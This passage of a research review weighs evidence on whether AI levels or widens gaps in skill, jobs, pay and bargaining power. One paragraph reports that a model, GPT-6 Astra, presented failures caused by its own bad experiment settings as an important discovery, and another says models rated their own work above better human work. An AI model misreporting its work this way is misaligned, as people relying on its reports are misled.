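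These developers mostly used AI that suggested or drafted code. Since then, many programmers have moved to agents, which can also run a program and correct its errors.

### What people bring to a coding agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the largest study of who succeeds with an agent. It covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80 per cent of the decisions about how to do it.

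A Claude model read each session and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale, from novice to expert. It considered how precisely users gave directions, what they asked the agent to check, and whether they corrected the agent more than it corrected them. The rating measures domain expertise, meaning command of the problem being solved, rather than job title. An accountant who has never used the programming language Python but knows which rules a program must apply to the accounts counts as an expert on that task, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner.

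Anthropic's strictest measure of success was "verified success". A session counted only if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and the session contained firm evidence of this, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's confirmation.

| | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
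| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and month. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the problem was almost as useful as mastery. Experts also got more done with each instruction, typically setting off 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices.

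Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for everyone else. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than people in software jobs.

### Levelling and amplification together

An agent can level one skill and amplify another at the same time. Suppose a company needs a program to check its accounts, and the program's quality is the square root of the product of accounting knowledge and coding skill. The agent's coding skill is 9.

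| | Accounting | Coding | Quality alone | Quality with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 9 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Programmer | 4 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Beginner at both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Knowing how to code no longer gives the programmer an advantage, and the accountant, who used to produce half as much as the programmer, now produces more. But the accountant's lead over the beginner grows from 2 to 6. Neither of them could code, so the agent multiplies their output by the same factor. Accounting knowledge therefore makes a bigger absolute difference to the result, though the accountant still produces three times as much as the beginner.

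Anthropic's results fit this example, but they can't show that domain expertise matters more than before, because nobody measured how the same people would have done without the agent. If, without it, novices would have succeeded 2 per cent of the time and experts 15 per cent, the agent widened the gap from 13 percentage points to 18 but cut the ratio of their success rates from 7.5 to 2.2. The data do show that experts still have a large advantage when both groups use the agent.

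### How far to trust the Claude Code results

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it benefits if people in every profession believe they can use it. It also used its own model to rate both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a successful session could make a user look more expert.

The ratings of expertise and success also overlap. Asking the agent to check its work made a user look more expert, and passing tests counted as evidence of success. Someone who asked for more tests could therefore score higher on both even if their program was no better. Partial success didn't require such evidence, and the gap for it is much smaller in relative terms (77 per cent against 91 or 92).

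People chose to use Claude Code rather than being randomly assigned to it. A lawyer who opens a coding agent probably likes computers more than most lawyers do, so the small gap between occupations is weak evidence of how the average lawyer would do. Managers may also have done well partly because they are more likely to tell the agent that they got what they wanted, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone went on to use the code.

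### Who has to supply the judgement

One explanation fits most of these results. AI assistance levels people when the AI, or whoever set the task, decides what is worth doing and whether an answer is good enough to act on, but it helps stronger people more when users must make those judgements themselves.

The task supplied the judgement in Cruces and colleagues' Argentine experiment, and the assistant supplied it in customer support. The Kenyan business owners had to judge for themselves which advice suited their business, and the debaters had to judge which evidence would withstand rebuttal. The explanation also accounts for the debaters' mixed results, since a student can copy a clear structure from ChatGPT without knowing which of its claims are true.

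General ability doesn't guarantee the right judgement. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, highly selected consultants followed GPT-4's advice and chose the wrong brand. A person needs to know enough about the particular problem to notice that something is wrong.

A rival explanation is that the gains depend on skill with AI itself. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineers, to spend three days learning how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while others could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group scored 56 per cent on the exam that followed, and the other group scored 48 per cent. The benefit did not vary significantly with students' grades or previous knowledge, but students who were better at questioning an AI and checking its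 answers gained more.

This evidence is about learning, not about work done with AI. Uneven dropout also weakens it, since twenty students left the group without ChatGPT and only nine left the group with it. Anand and Idan are inconsistent about how they measured skill with AI, saying in one place that students assessed their own and in another that the researchers inferred it from behaviour. This skill also includes checking answers, so it is partly a measure of judgement.

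Another part of the experiment supports the judgement explanation. Some novices with ChatGPT also received a list of the main topics and the order in which to study them, so they did not have to decide for themselves what to learn next. They averaged 45 per cent on the exam, compared with 38 per cent for novices with ChatGPT alone, though the difference could be due to chance. Their scores were also less spread out. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

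The main weakness of the judgement explanation is that it came after the results. Almost every task takes some judgement, so the explanation can be made to fit any task where stronger people gained more. The studies also differ in other ways. The Kenyan owners had months to act on the advice and could lose money by following it, while the Argentines spent about ten minutes on an imaginary problem. To test the explanation, researchers would need to say beforehand which tasks require users to supply the judgement, then check whether those are the ones where AI fails to narrow the gap.

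### Whether models will learn to judge

If models could supply the judgement themselves, experts would lose much of their advantage. Anthropic suggests watching for a fall in the benefit of expertise, which would be a sign that this had begun. Over its seven months of data, success rates rose for both software workers and others, but the gap between them stayed the same.

The research group Epoch AI has tested more directly what models can do without an expert. In an October test, six models each attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models received about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

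*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but allowed them so little text that 22 per cent of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. Someone who knew how such experiments go wrong would have checked the settings first.

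In November, Epoch tested six newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's general index of AI ability. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, so a user could not rely on the model to judge whether its answer was good enough.

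However, models are improving quickly. Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Scores have also risen on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of real freelance projects that AI can complete well enough for a paying client. In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5 per cent, according to *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, about double the figure for another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8.

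These tests measure AI working alone, so they don't show how far apart a novice and an expert would be if both used it. Better models could make expertise more valuable for a while. Suppose a client accepts a 100-part project only if at least 98 parts are right, and an expert corrects 80 per cent of the AI's mistakes while a novice corrects 20 per cent.

| Parts the AI gets right | Right after the expert's corrections | Right after the novice's corrections | Whose work the client accepts |
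|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 92 | 68 | Neither |
| 90 | 98 | 92 | Only the expert's |
| 98 | 99.6 | 98.4 | Both |

The expert's lead in quality shrinks at every step, from 24 parts to 6 and then about 1. But the expert's lead in accepted work appears only when the AI is nearly good enough, and disappears once the AI can meet the client's standard on its own. Current models seem to fit the first two rows for most of Epoch's tasks and the last row for basic charts. The expert could keep the lead for longer if the remaining mistakes are the ones novices find hardest to spot.

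### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could recruit people with different amounts of knowledge in a field such as accounting, and separately measure how well they use AI. They would randomly assign each person to work with no AI, an older agent or the newest one. Everyone would then do a realistic project, such as finding out why a company's profits had fallen.

Half of the participants in each group would receive only the client's request. The other half would also receive an expert's instructions on which questions to answer, which records to use and how to check the results. Graders who didn't know who had used AI would mark the work, and the client would decide whether to accept it.

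If the judgement explanation is right, agents should narrow the gap between novices and experts more when people have the expert's instructions than when they have the request alone. If the instructions make no difference, the explanation is probably wrong. If people who are good with AI do well with the request alone, even when they know little accounting, then skill with AI matters more than domain expertise. If the newest agent reduces the experts' lead with the request alone much more than the older agent does, that lead is unlikely to last.

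The experiment would have to be large. With 142 students, Roldán-Monés could reliably detect an average effect only if it was at least 0.4 SD. Detecting a difference of that size between the gains of two equally sized groups takes about four times as many people, nearly 570, and comparing two agents with and without instructions would take more. A large firm that already gives its staff agents could run part of the experiment cheaply by randomly choosing which teams also get an expert's checklist.

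## Do smaller gaps on a task become smaller gaps in jobs and income?

Researchers who study levelling give people AI to help with a task, but an employer can also choose how many people to keep. Suppose a support centre has six workers who each resolve two issues an hour and six who each resolve three, which makes 30 an hour. An AI assistant raises the slower six to three an hour, which closes the gap. If customers still bring 30 issues an hour, ten workers can handle them all and the centre can lay off two. The ten who stay perform equally well, but the other two have lost their pay.

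The centre could also have AI resolve half of the issues by itself, and would then need only five workers. This is replacement, in which a firm gives a task to AI instead of to a worker. With assistance, the worker still does the task, with AI's help. Assistance need not eliminate any jobs if lower costs bring in more customers. If customers raised 36 issues an hour, the centre would still need all twelve workers.

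The experiments don't account for AI replacing workers, as the Harvard economist Lichtinger points out. They also can't show how AI affects inequality between occupations. AI may help far more with well-paid office work than with low-paid service work. The pay gap between accountants and cleaners could then grow even as pay among accountants becomes more equal.

Easier entry into well-paid occupations, which Autor and Thompson describe, tends to narrow pay gaps. In Lichtinger's account, the overall effect on pay depends on whether this outweighs the widening effect of extra productivity among people in well-paid jobs.

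### Fewer junior jobs

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked for signs that AI was replacing workers in the online résumés of 65 million people at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, which was 3.7 per cent of the firms, with about 16 per cent of the jobs.

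From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at firms that adopted AI as at other firms. It then began to fall at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 per cent lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment showed no similar change. The adopters mostly cut back on hiring juniors and did not dismiss more of them.

Hosseini and Lichtinger explain how AI can help juniors most and still reduce the demand for them. Suppose each case at a law firm takes a junior four hours of research and six hours of drafting. AI takes over the research and halves the drafting time, which leaves three hours. It also makes juniors good enough to take over one hour of a senior lawyer's work. Each case now takes four hours of junior work instead of ten, so the firm would need two and a half times as many cases to keep all its juniors busy. An experiment on drafting alone would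 show only that juniors draft faster with AI.

Job adverts support part of this account. At firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became less common in adverts for junior jobs. But senior tasks did not measurably move into those adverts, which is early evidence, at least among these firms, against Autor's hope that AI would let less experienced people do expert work.

Junior employment began to fall only months after ChatGPT came out, before firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If those expectations were wrong, the jobs may come back.

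Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found a similar pattern in payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work language models could help with or do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment kept growing.

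Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand tasks over to Claude, and was flat or rising where users mainly work through tasks with its help. Changes in base pay differed little by age or exposure to AI, so employers seem to have adjusted the number of jobs rather than pay. But the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid jobs.

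These figures don't prove that AI caused the decline. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the shortfall in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with the least exposed fifth, falls from 18 percentage points to 9. Exposed occupations had also boomed early in the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. For 2022 to 2024, a national survey shows a gap of only about 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll data.

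### Danish workers and their pay

A better test is to compare people and firms that use AI with similar ones that don't. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers and teachers. They linked the workers' answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how users and non-users had fared since chatbots arrived.

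A study of Danish workers found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and its estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2 per cent. It found no effect even among people who used chatbots every day or reported large productivity gains. Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

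After two years, gains on tasks had not raised the average user's pay. But chatbot users were more likely than others to have changed occupation, often to office or IT support jobs that require no formal qualification. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but there were too few of them to raise the average. Their faster growth fits Autor's idea that AI can open up better-paid work, although people who change occupation may be unusually ambitious and might have earned more without AI.

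The Danish and American results may both be right, because they concern different uses of AI. The Danish study measured whether employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, which mostly assist workers. Hosseini and Lichtinger identified firms that were hiring people to build AI into their operations, which is more likely to replace workers. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before AI agents came into wide use.

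### The remote-work explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that working from home explains much of the fall in junior hiring. Managers find it harder to supervise and teach people at a distance, which makes inexperienced staff less attractive to hire. The occupations that moved online during the pandemic are largely the ones exposed to AI (correlation 0.77), so researchers can easily mistake one effect for the other.

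Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. By 2025, the junior share of new hires had fallen by about 5 percentage points more in occupations one standard deviation above average in exposure to AI than in those one standard deviation below. The difference was about the same when they measured exposure to remote work instead. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and often could have been due to chance.

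Brynjolfsson and colleagues got a different result when they accounted for remote work in the payroll data. The 18-point shortfall among young workers shrank only to between 15 and 17 points, depending on the measure. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They suspect the two studies disagree because theirs uses payrolls and the other uses online profiles and adverts.

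Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison of firms doesn't fully avoid the problem, because earlier research suggests that firms with remote work were later more likely to adopt AI. Leigh cites an Australian government report that found entry-level employment had mostly held up.

There is good evidence that young Americans are getting fewer jobs in occupations exposed to AI, but weaker evidence that AI is the cause. Remote work can't easily explain why the fall is steepest in occupations where people hand tasks to AI, or why those tasks are disappearing from adverts for junior jobs. AI probably accounts for some of the decline, but nobody has reliably measured how much.

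### Call centres

Customer support is a natural place to look for the effect of levelling on jobs, because an AI assistant there raised output by 15 per cent and helped the weakest workers most. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reports that call-centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009.

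If output per worker had risen by 15 per cent in every call centre and the number of calls had stayed the same, the industry would have needed 13 per cent fewer workers. The actual fall was smaller, which could mean that many centres don't use such tools or that demand has grown. The fall could also have little to do with AI, for instance if customers now solve more problems through apps. A global headcount can't show whether the people who lost work were the novices whom AI had helped. It does show that the gaps between people who have a job can shrink while the number of those jobs falls.

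Most of the workers in the customer-support study were in the Philippines, where outsourcing is still growing. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry, which includes more than call centres, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that AI may make it easier to trade work between countries by removing language barriers. An earlier tool that translated eBay listings raised exports through the site by 17.5 per cent. AI could therefore reduce call-centre work worldwide and still move some of what remains to countries with lower wages.

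### When every application looks good

People also need to show employers what they can do, and levelling can make this harder. Before chatbots, a well-tailored application took effort. Able applicants found it easier to write one, so employers could treat it as a sign of ability. If AI writes a good application for everyone, employers can no longer judge ability this way.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where applicants send a short proposal and a price. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says employers there receive about 60 applications within a few minutes. Before language models, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised an applicant's chances of being hired as much as a $26 price cut, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Tailored proposals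 also predicted who would complete the job successfully. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success.

Galdin and Silbert estimated how this affects hiring by modeling the market with data collected before language models, then simulating the same market without written proposals.

| | Change without written proposals |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
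| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |

Able coders lose out in the simulation because they tend to charge more, and employers can no longer tell that they are worth the higher price. Other information, such as a worker's reputation on the site, explains only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. Employers barely benefit, because hiring weaker workers roughly offsets what they save on wages.

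People's chances of getting hired become more equal here, although their ability to do the work has not changed. The estimates are for an extreme case in which proposals carry no information, and they leave out any effect of AI on the coding itself.

Two other studies support this. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), also about Freelancer, found that employers began giving cover letters less weight within six months of the arrival of an AI writing tool. It warns that losing this signal could do more harm in markets where employers have fewer credible alternatives. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters most but did not get them more interviews, because it mainly improved standard passages that recruiters don't care much about. If employers rely on references and past jobs instead, first-time job seekers would have the least to show.

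### Wages and income from wealth

AI could still make wages more equal across the economy. RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* describes a model by Fenella Carpena and Simon Galle in which language models raise average real income by 8.7 per cent, and that of people who left school without a diploma by 9.3 per cent. Less educated people gain more in the model because many of them do manual work that AI can't take over, and they benefit as the whole economy becomes more productive. Their extra gain doesn't come from novices catching up with experts. The result depends on how easily workers can change occupation. It also rests on strong assumptions, since Carpena and Galle scale gains measured among management consultants to other jobs.

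Even then, income from wealth could make total income less equal. Suppose household A has no wealth and household B has £1.5 million. AI raises A's wages, lowers B's, and raises the return on wealth from 4 to 6 per cent.

| | Household A | Household B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages before AI | £30,000 | £90,000 | 3.0 |
| Total income before AI | £30,000 | £150,000 | 5.0 |
| Wages after AI | £32,000 | £80,000 | 2.5 |
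| Total income after AI | £32,000 | £170,000 | 5.3 |

The gap in wages narrows, but the gap in total income widens. If B saves the extra £30,000 its wealth now earns, it will receive another £1,800 the following year, so the income gap keeps growing.

*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) explains why automation might raise the return on wealth. When machines or software take over tasks, firms want more capital, such as equipment and computers. In a textbook model, savers eventually supply all of it at the old rate of return, and workers receive the gains from automation. The paper instead assumes that savers supply more capital only for a higher return, so the return stays higher and some of the gains go to people who already own wealth.

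Fortunes in the model grow until a family spends or loses everything, which happens at random. In the simplest version, without economic growth,

r − ρ = pσα.

Here r is the return on wealth and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. Fortunes grow faster when r − ρ is larger. The yearly chance of losing a fortune is p, and σ measures how much people dislike uneven spending over time. Capital's share of income after wear and tear is α, and automation raises it. If p is 0.04 and σ is 2, an increase in α from 0.2 to 0.3 raises r − ρ from 1.6 to 2.4 percentage points.

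The same α determines how unequal incomes are at the top. Among households with equal wages, the income needed to be in the richest 0.1 per cent is 10^α times the income needed to be in the richest 1 per cent. In this example, that ratio rises from about 1.6 to 2.

Moll and colleagues used a fuller model to simulate the automation of routine American jobs between 1980 and 2014. In the simulation, incomes rose by 55 per cent for the top 0.1 per cent and fell by 5 to 10 per cent for most of the bottom half. Wages also became less equal, because routine jobs were concentrated in the middle and at the bottom of the wage scale. Real wages fell by 10 per cent for workers a quarter of the way up that scale and rose by 7 per cent for those near the top.

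AI may affect wages differently from earlier automation. Rockall and colleagues adapted this model to Britain. In their simulation, AI made wages more equal by taking over work in highly paid jobs, whereas earlier automation raised the Gini coefficient for wages by 2.05 points. Wealth inequality rose by about the same amount with either technology.

These are simulations, and neither measures what generative AI has done so far. Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on wealthy Americans' investments has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, which fits their theory. But they accept that capital's share of income may have grown partly because firms raised their profit margins.

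### The data that would settle it

Researchers would need data linking the same people's performance on a task to their household income. Denmark comes closest to having this data, because its official records already include monthly pay, hours and personal wealth, and Humlum and Vestergaard have linked pay and hours to surveys of AI use. Researchers would also need to measure how well each person worked before AI, and to ask employers which tasks AI assists with and which it has taken over. Records of remote work would help separate the two explanations for the fall in junior hiring.

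A large employer could provide stronger evidence by randomly assigning its branches to give staff an AI assistant, hand whole tasks to AI, or carry on as before. Researchers would then track the branches' original staff and everyone who applied for a job there for several years. If weaker workers' pay caught up and the branches kept hiring juniors, levelling would have extended to jobs and wages. If performance converged but pay did not, or if the branches hired fewer juniors, levelling would have been limited to the task.

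Such an experiment could not measure the effect on capital income, because the return on wealth depends on the whole economy. To measure that effect, researchers would need many years of tax and wealth records showing both wages and investment income for the same households. They would also have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of interest rates and profit margins.

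## Does everyone get the same AI, and what is a stronger model worth?

In most experiments on whether AI narrows gaps in ability, everyone in the AI group gets the same tool, and researchers often show them how to use it. Outside experiments, people and their employers decide whether to use AI, and those with more education and money use it more. In *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, a review of research up to February 2026, Imas argues that this difference is why AI looks more equalising in controlled studies than in surveys.

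Suppose weaker workers produce 10 units and stronger workers 20, and AI adds 6 units to a weaker worker's output and 3 to a stronger worker's. If everyone used AI, the gap would fall from 10 units to 7. But if only 42 per cent of the weaker workers and 77 per cent of the stronger ones use it, average outputs are 12.5 and 22.3, and the gap is 9.8. The difference in use removes almost all of the levelling, even though AI still adds more to the output of each weaker worker who uses it.

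### Who uses AI

*Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) reports that in a US Census Bureau survey, 77 per cent of adults in households earning at least $150,000 had used AI in the previous two months, compared with 42 per cent in households earning under $25,000. These figures compare income groups, not weaker and stronger workers. The Bureau released them in April 2026, but they date from June 2025, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*.

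Newer surveys about AI at work show similar divisions. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) covers March 2026. Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group that campaigns on economic inequality, published *AI at Work* (2026), which uses a June Ipsos poll of 1,533 people.

| What people reported | Higher group | Lower group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
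| Used AI in the past two months | Bachelor's degree: 75% | No high-school diploma: 33% | Bailey |
| Use AI daily (US and UK workers) | High earners: over 60% | Lower earners: 16% | Bailey |
| Have used AI at work to interpret, translate or summarise | Bachelor's degree or more: 46% | High school or less: 16% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Use AI at work at least monthly | White-collar: 54% | Blue-collar: 21% | Groundwork Collaborative |

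Much of this comes from the kind of work people do. A roofer has fewer documents to summarise than an accountant. *Artificial Intelligence*, Gallup's regular tracker, reports that in August 2026, 44 per cent of American employees in technology used AI daily, compared with 29 per cent in finance, 24 per cent in professional services and no more than 17 per cent in any other industry. These differences in use overstate how unequal access is, since many people who don't use AI could open a free chatbot.

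But access doesn't guarantee use. In a study of 100,000 engineers at 500 firms, described by Imas, only about half had started using AI coding tools 18 months after their employer bought them. In a survey he also cites, 82 per cent of employees used AI regularly where leaders supported it, against 41 per cent where they did not, and only a quarter of frontline staff had that support. Danish workers who took up ChatGPT were earning more than those who didn't even before it existed. Gallup's *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) likewise reports that American users are more likely to hold good jobs already.

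The benefits of AI are even less equal than its use. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work*. Nine per cent of workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Time savings rose steeply with income, education and seniority. These are workers' own estimates, and people who like AI may well exaggerate them.

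### Whether the gaps are closing

AI use is still spreading. Gallup found that 45 per cent of American employees used it at work at least a few times a year in August 2025, and 53 per cent in August 2026. Daily use grew proportionally faster, from 10 per cent (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*) to 16 per cent. But *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that so far even frequent users mostly report spending less time on searching and writing, with no change in collaboration or mental effort.

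The figures by income each come from a single survey, so they can't show a trend. Anthropic's Economic Index (2026), which tracks where and how people use Claude, gives better evidence of how use is changing across places. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of total use in the five American states with the heaviest use per person fell from 30 to 24 per cent, adjusted for population. But the states are converging more slowly than before. Anthropic now expects them to reach roughly equal use in five to nine years, up from its earlier estimate of two to five.

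The gap between countries widened slightly, with the top 20 countries' share rising from 45 to 48 per cent on the same kind of measure. The Index covers only Claude, so it would not show if people in poorer countries were catching up by using other companies' models.

An early start may also be an advantage in itself. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had a conversation success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 after Anthropic also accounted for country, model and type of use. Perhaps people learn by using AI, in which case latecomers can learn too. But Claude judged which conversations had succeeded, and people who had no success with it may have stopped using it before the data were collected.

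Imas sees two possible futures. In "catch-up", cheaper tools and better training bring in the people who gain most from AI in experiments. In "lock-in", early users build on their lead. The gap in AI use will probably shrink, because a group in which 77 per cent already use it has little room to grow, but the gap in how much people get from it could keep growing.

### A market of bargaining agents

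When people compete, the value of a better model depends on what the other side uses. Someone haggling over a car needs to do well against whatever model the seller has, while someone who wants a clear letter only needs a model that writes clearly, whatever other people use.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured this advantage among 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without consulting anyone.

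Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. People exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Anthropic compared sales of the same item across all four runs and estimates that sellers with Opus got $2.68 more than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

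The table applies these estimates to an item that would sell for $20 if both sides had Haiku. Like Anthropic's calculation, it assumes that the two effects simply add up.

| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | $20.00 |
| Opus | Haiku | $22.68 |
| Haiku | Opus | $17.55 |
| Opus | Opus | $20.23 |

Either person gains about $2.50 by switching to Opus, whichever model the other has. If both switch, the price ends up almost where it began. If Opus cost an extra dollar per deal, both would buy it, and each would end up roughly a dollar worse off than if neither had, while the provider would collect two dollars. A stronger model can still create value for both sides if it finds trades that a weaker one would miss. Opus may have done so, since people with it made more deals, but some of those extra deals might otherwise have gone to people with Haiku.

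People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), averaging 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

This is a problem for Krier's argument that users will abandon an agent that serves them badly, because they can do that only if they can tell it is serving them badly. Residents whose agents settled with a factory for too little might be content with the deal.

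### How solid the estimates are

The participants were volunteers at one AI company who traded second-hand goods with colleagues. The price differences in the mixed markets come from deals that people never carried out. Chance alone would produce a seller's advantage at least this large about 3 per cent of the time, and a buyer's advantage at least this large about 1.5 per cent of the time. Anthropic warns that it could randomise the models but not which deals the agents closed, so the estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding promising partners.

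Equal average fairness ratings can't show that people found the individual deals fair, because both ends of the scale mean "unfair". A deal rated 1 and a deal rated 7 average 4, the same as two perfectly fair deals. A separate question about satisfaction avoids this problem. People were slightly happier with Opus's deals, by 0.2 points out of 7, but this could be chance. With so few participants, the survey could also have missed a real difference.

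Anthropic sells both models and charges more for Opus, so it benefits if customers believe that a better model pays for itself.

Its sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), was more controlled. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and agents traded the books after a five-minute chat with each person. Anthropic then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiation results more than the instructions did. The market's main weakness was that the agents had too little information about their owners. Given two books, an agent correctly predicted which one its owner preferred 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A longer conversation might fix some of that at no charge to the user.

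Researchers outside Anthropic have also found that models differ in bargaining skill. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents based on various language models negotiate as buyers and sellers of consumer products. Some models consistently got their users better deals than others. Agents also made costly mistakes, such as exceeding the buyer's budget or accepting an unreasonable price, so a poor agent can leave its user worse off than with no agent.

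The evidence is more mixed on how much the user matters. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no measurable effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. Anthropic notes that this conflicts with work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that agents' results depend on who instructs them and how. If they are right, giving everyone the same model would still leave some people with better bargainers.

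People may also knowingly choose a weaker agent. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out that users want agents partly to save effort, and will accept somewhat worse decisions in return. This is sensible when the agent is buying ping-pong balls, but less so when it is negotiating a salary.

### Complaining to a bank

In Project Deal, both sides had an AI agent. When a customer complains to a bank, the bank already has trained staff and lawyers, so AI may help the customer more than the bank.

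Shin, Kim and Shin tested this in *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, using more than a million complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau between 2015 and 2024. The agency passes complaints on to the companies and records how they respond. After ChatGPT came out, many more complaints showed signs of AI writing, and those complaints were more likely to win relief, such as a refund.

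People who use AI might also be more persistent or have stronger cases. Shin and colleagues used statistical methods to reduce this problem but concede that these can't remove it entirely, so they also ran controlled experiments. The results supported the idea that AI makes complaints clearer and more persuasive, and so more likely to succeed.

In this case, less educated people may not be behind in using AI. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI had helped write about 18 per cent of the text of such complaints by late 2024. The share was slightly higher in areas with fewer graduates (19.9 per cent) than in areas with more (17.4 per cent). The study could not identify who wrote each complaint, so the AI users in less educated areas may still have been the better educated residents.

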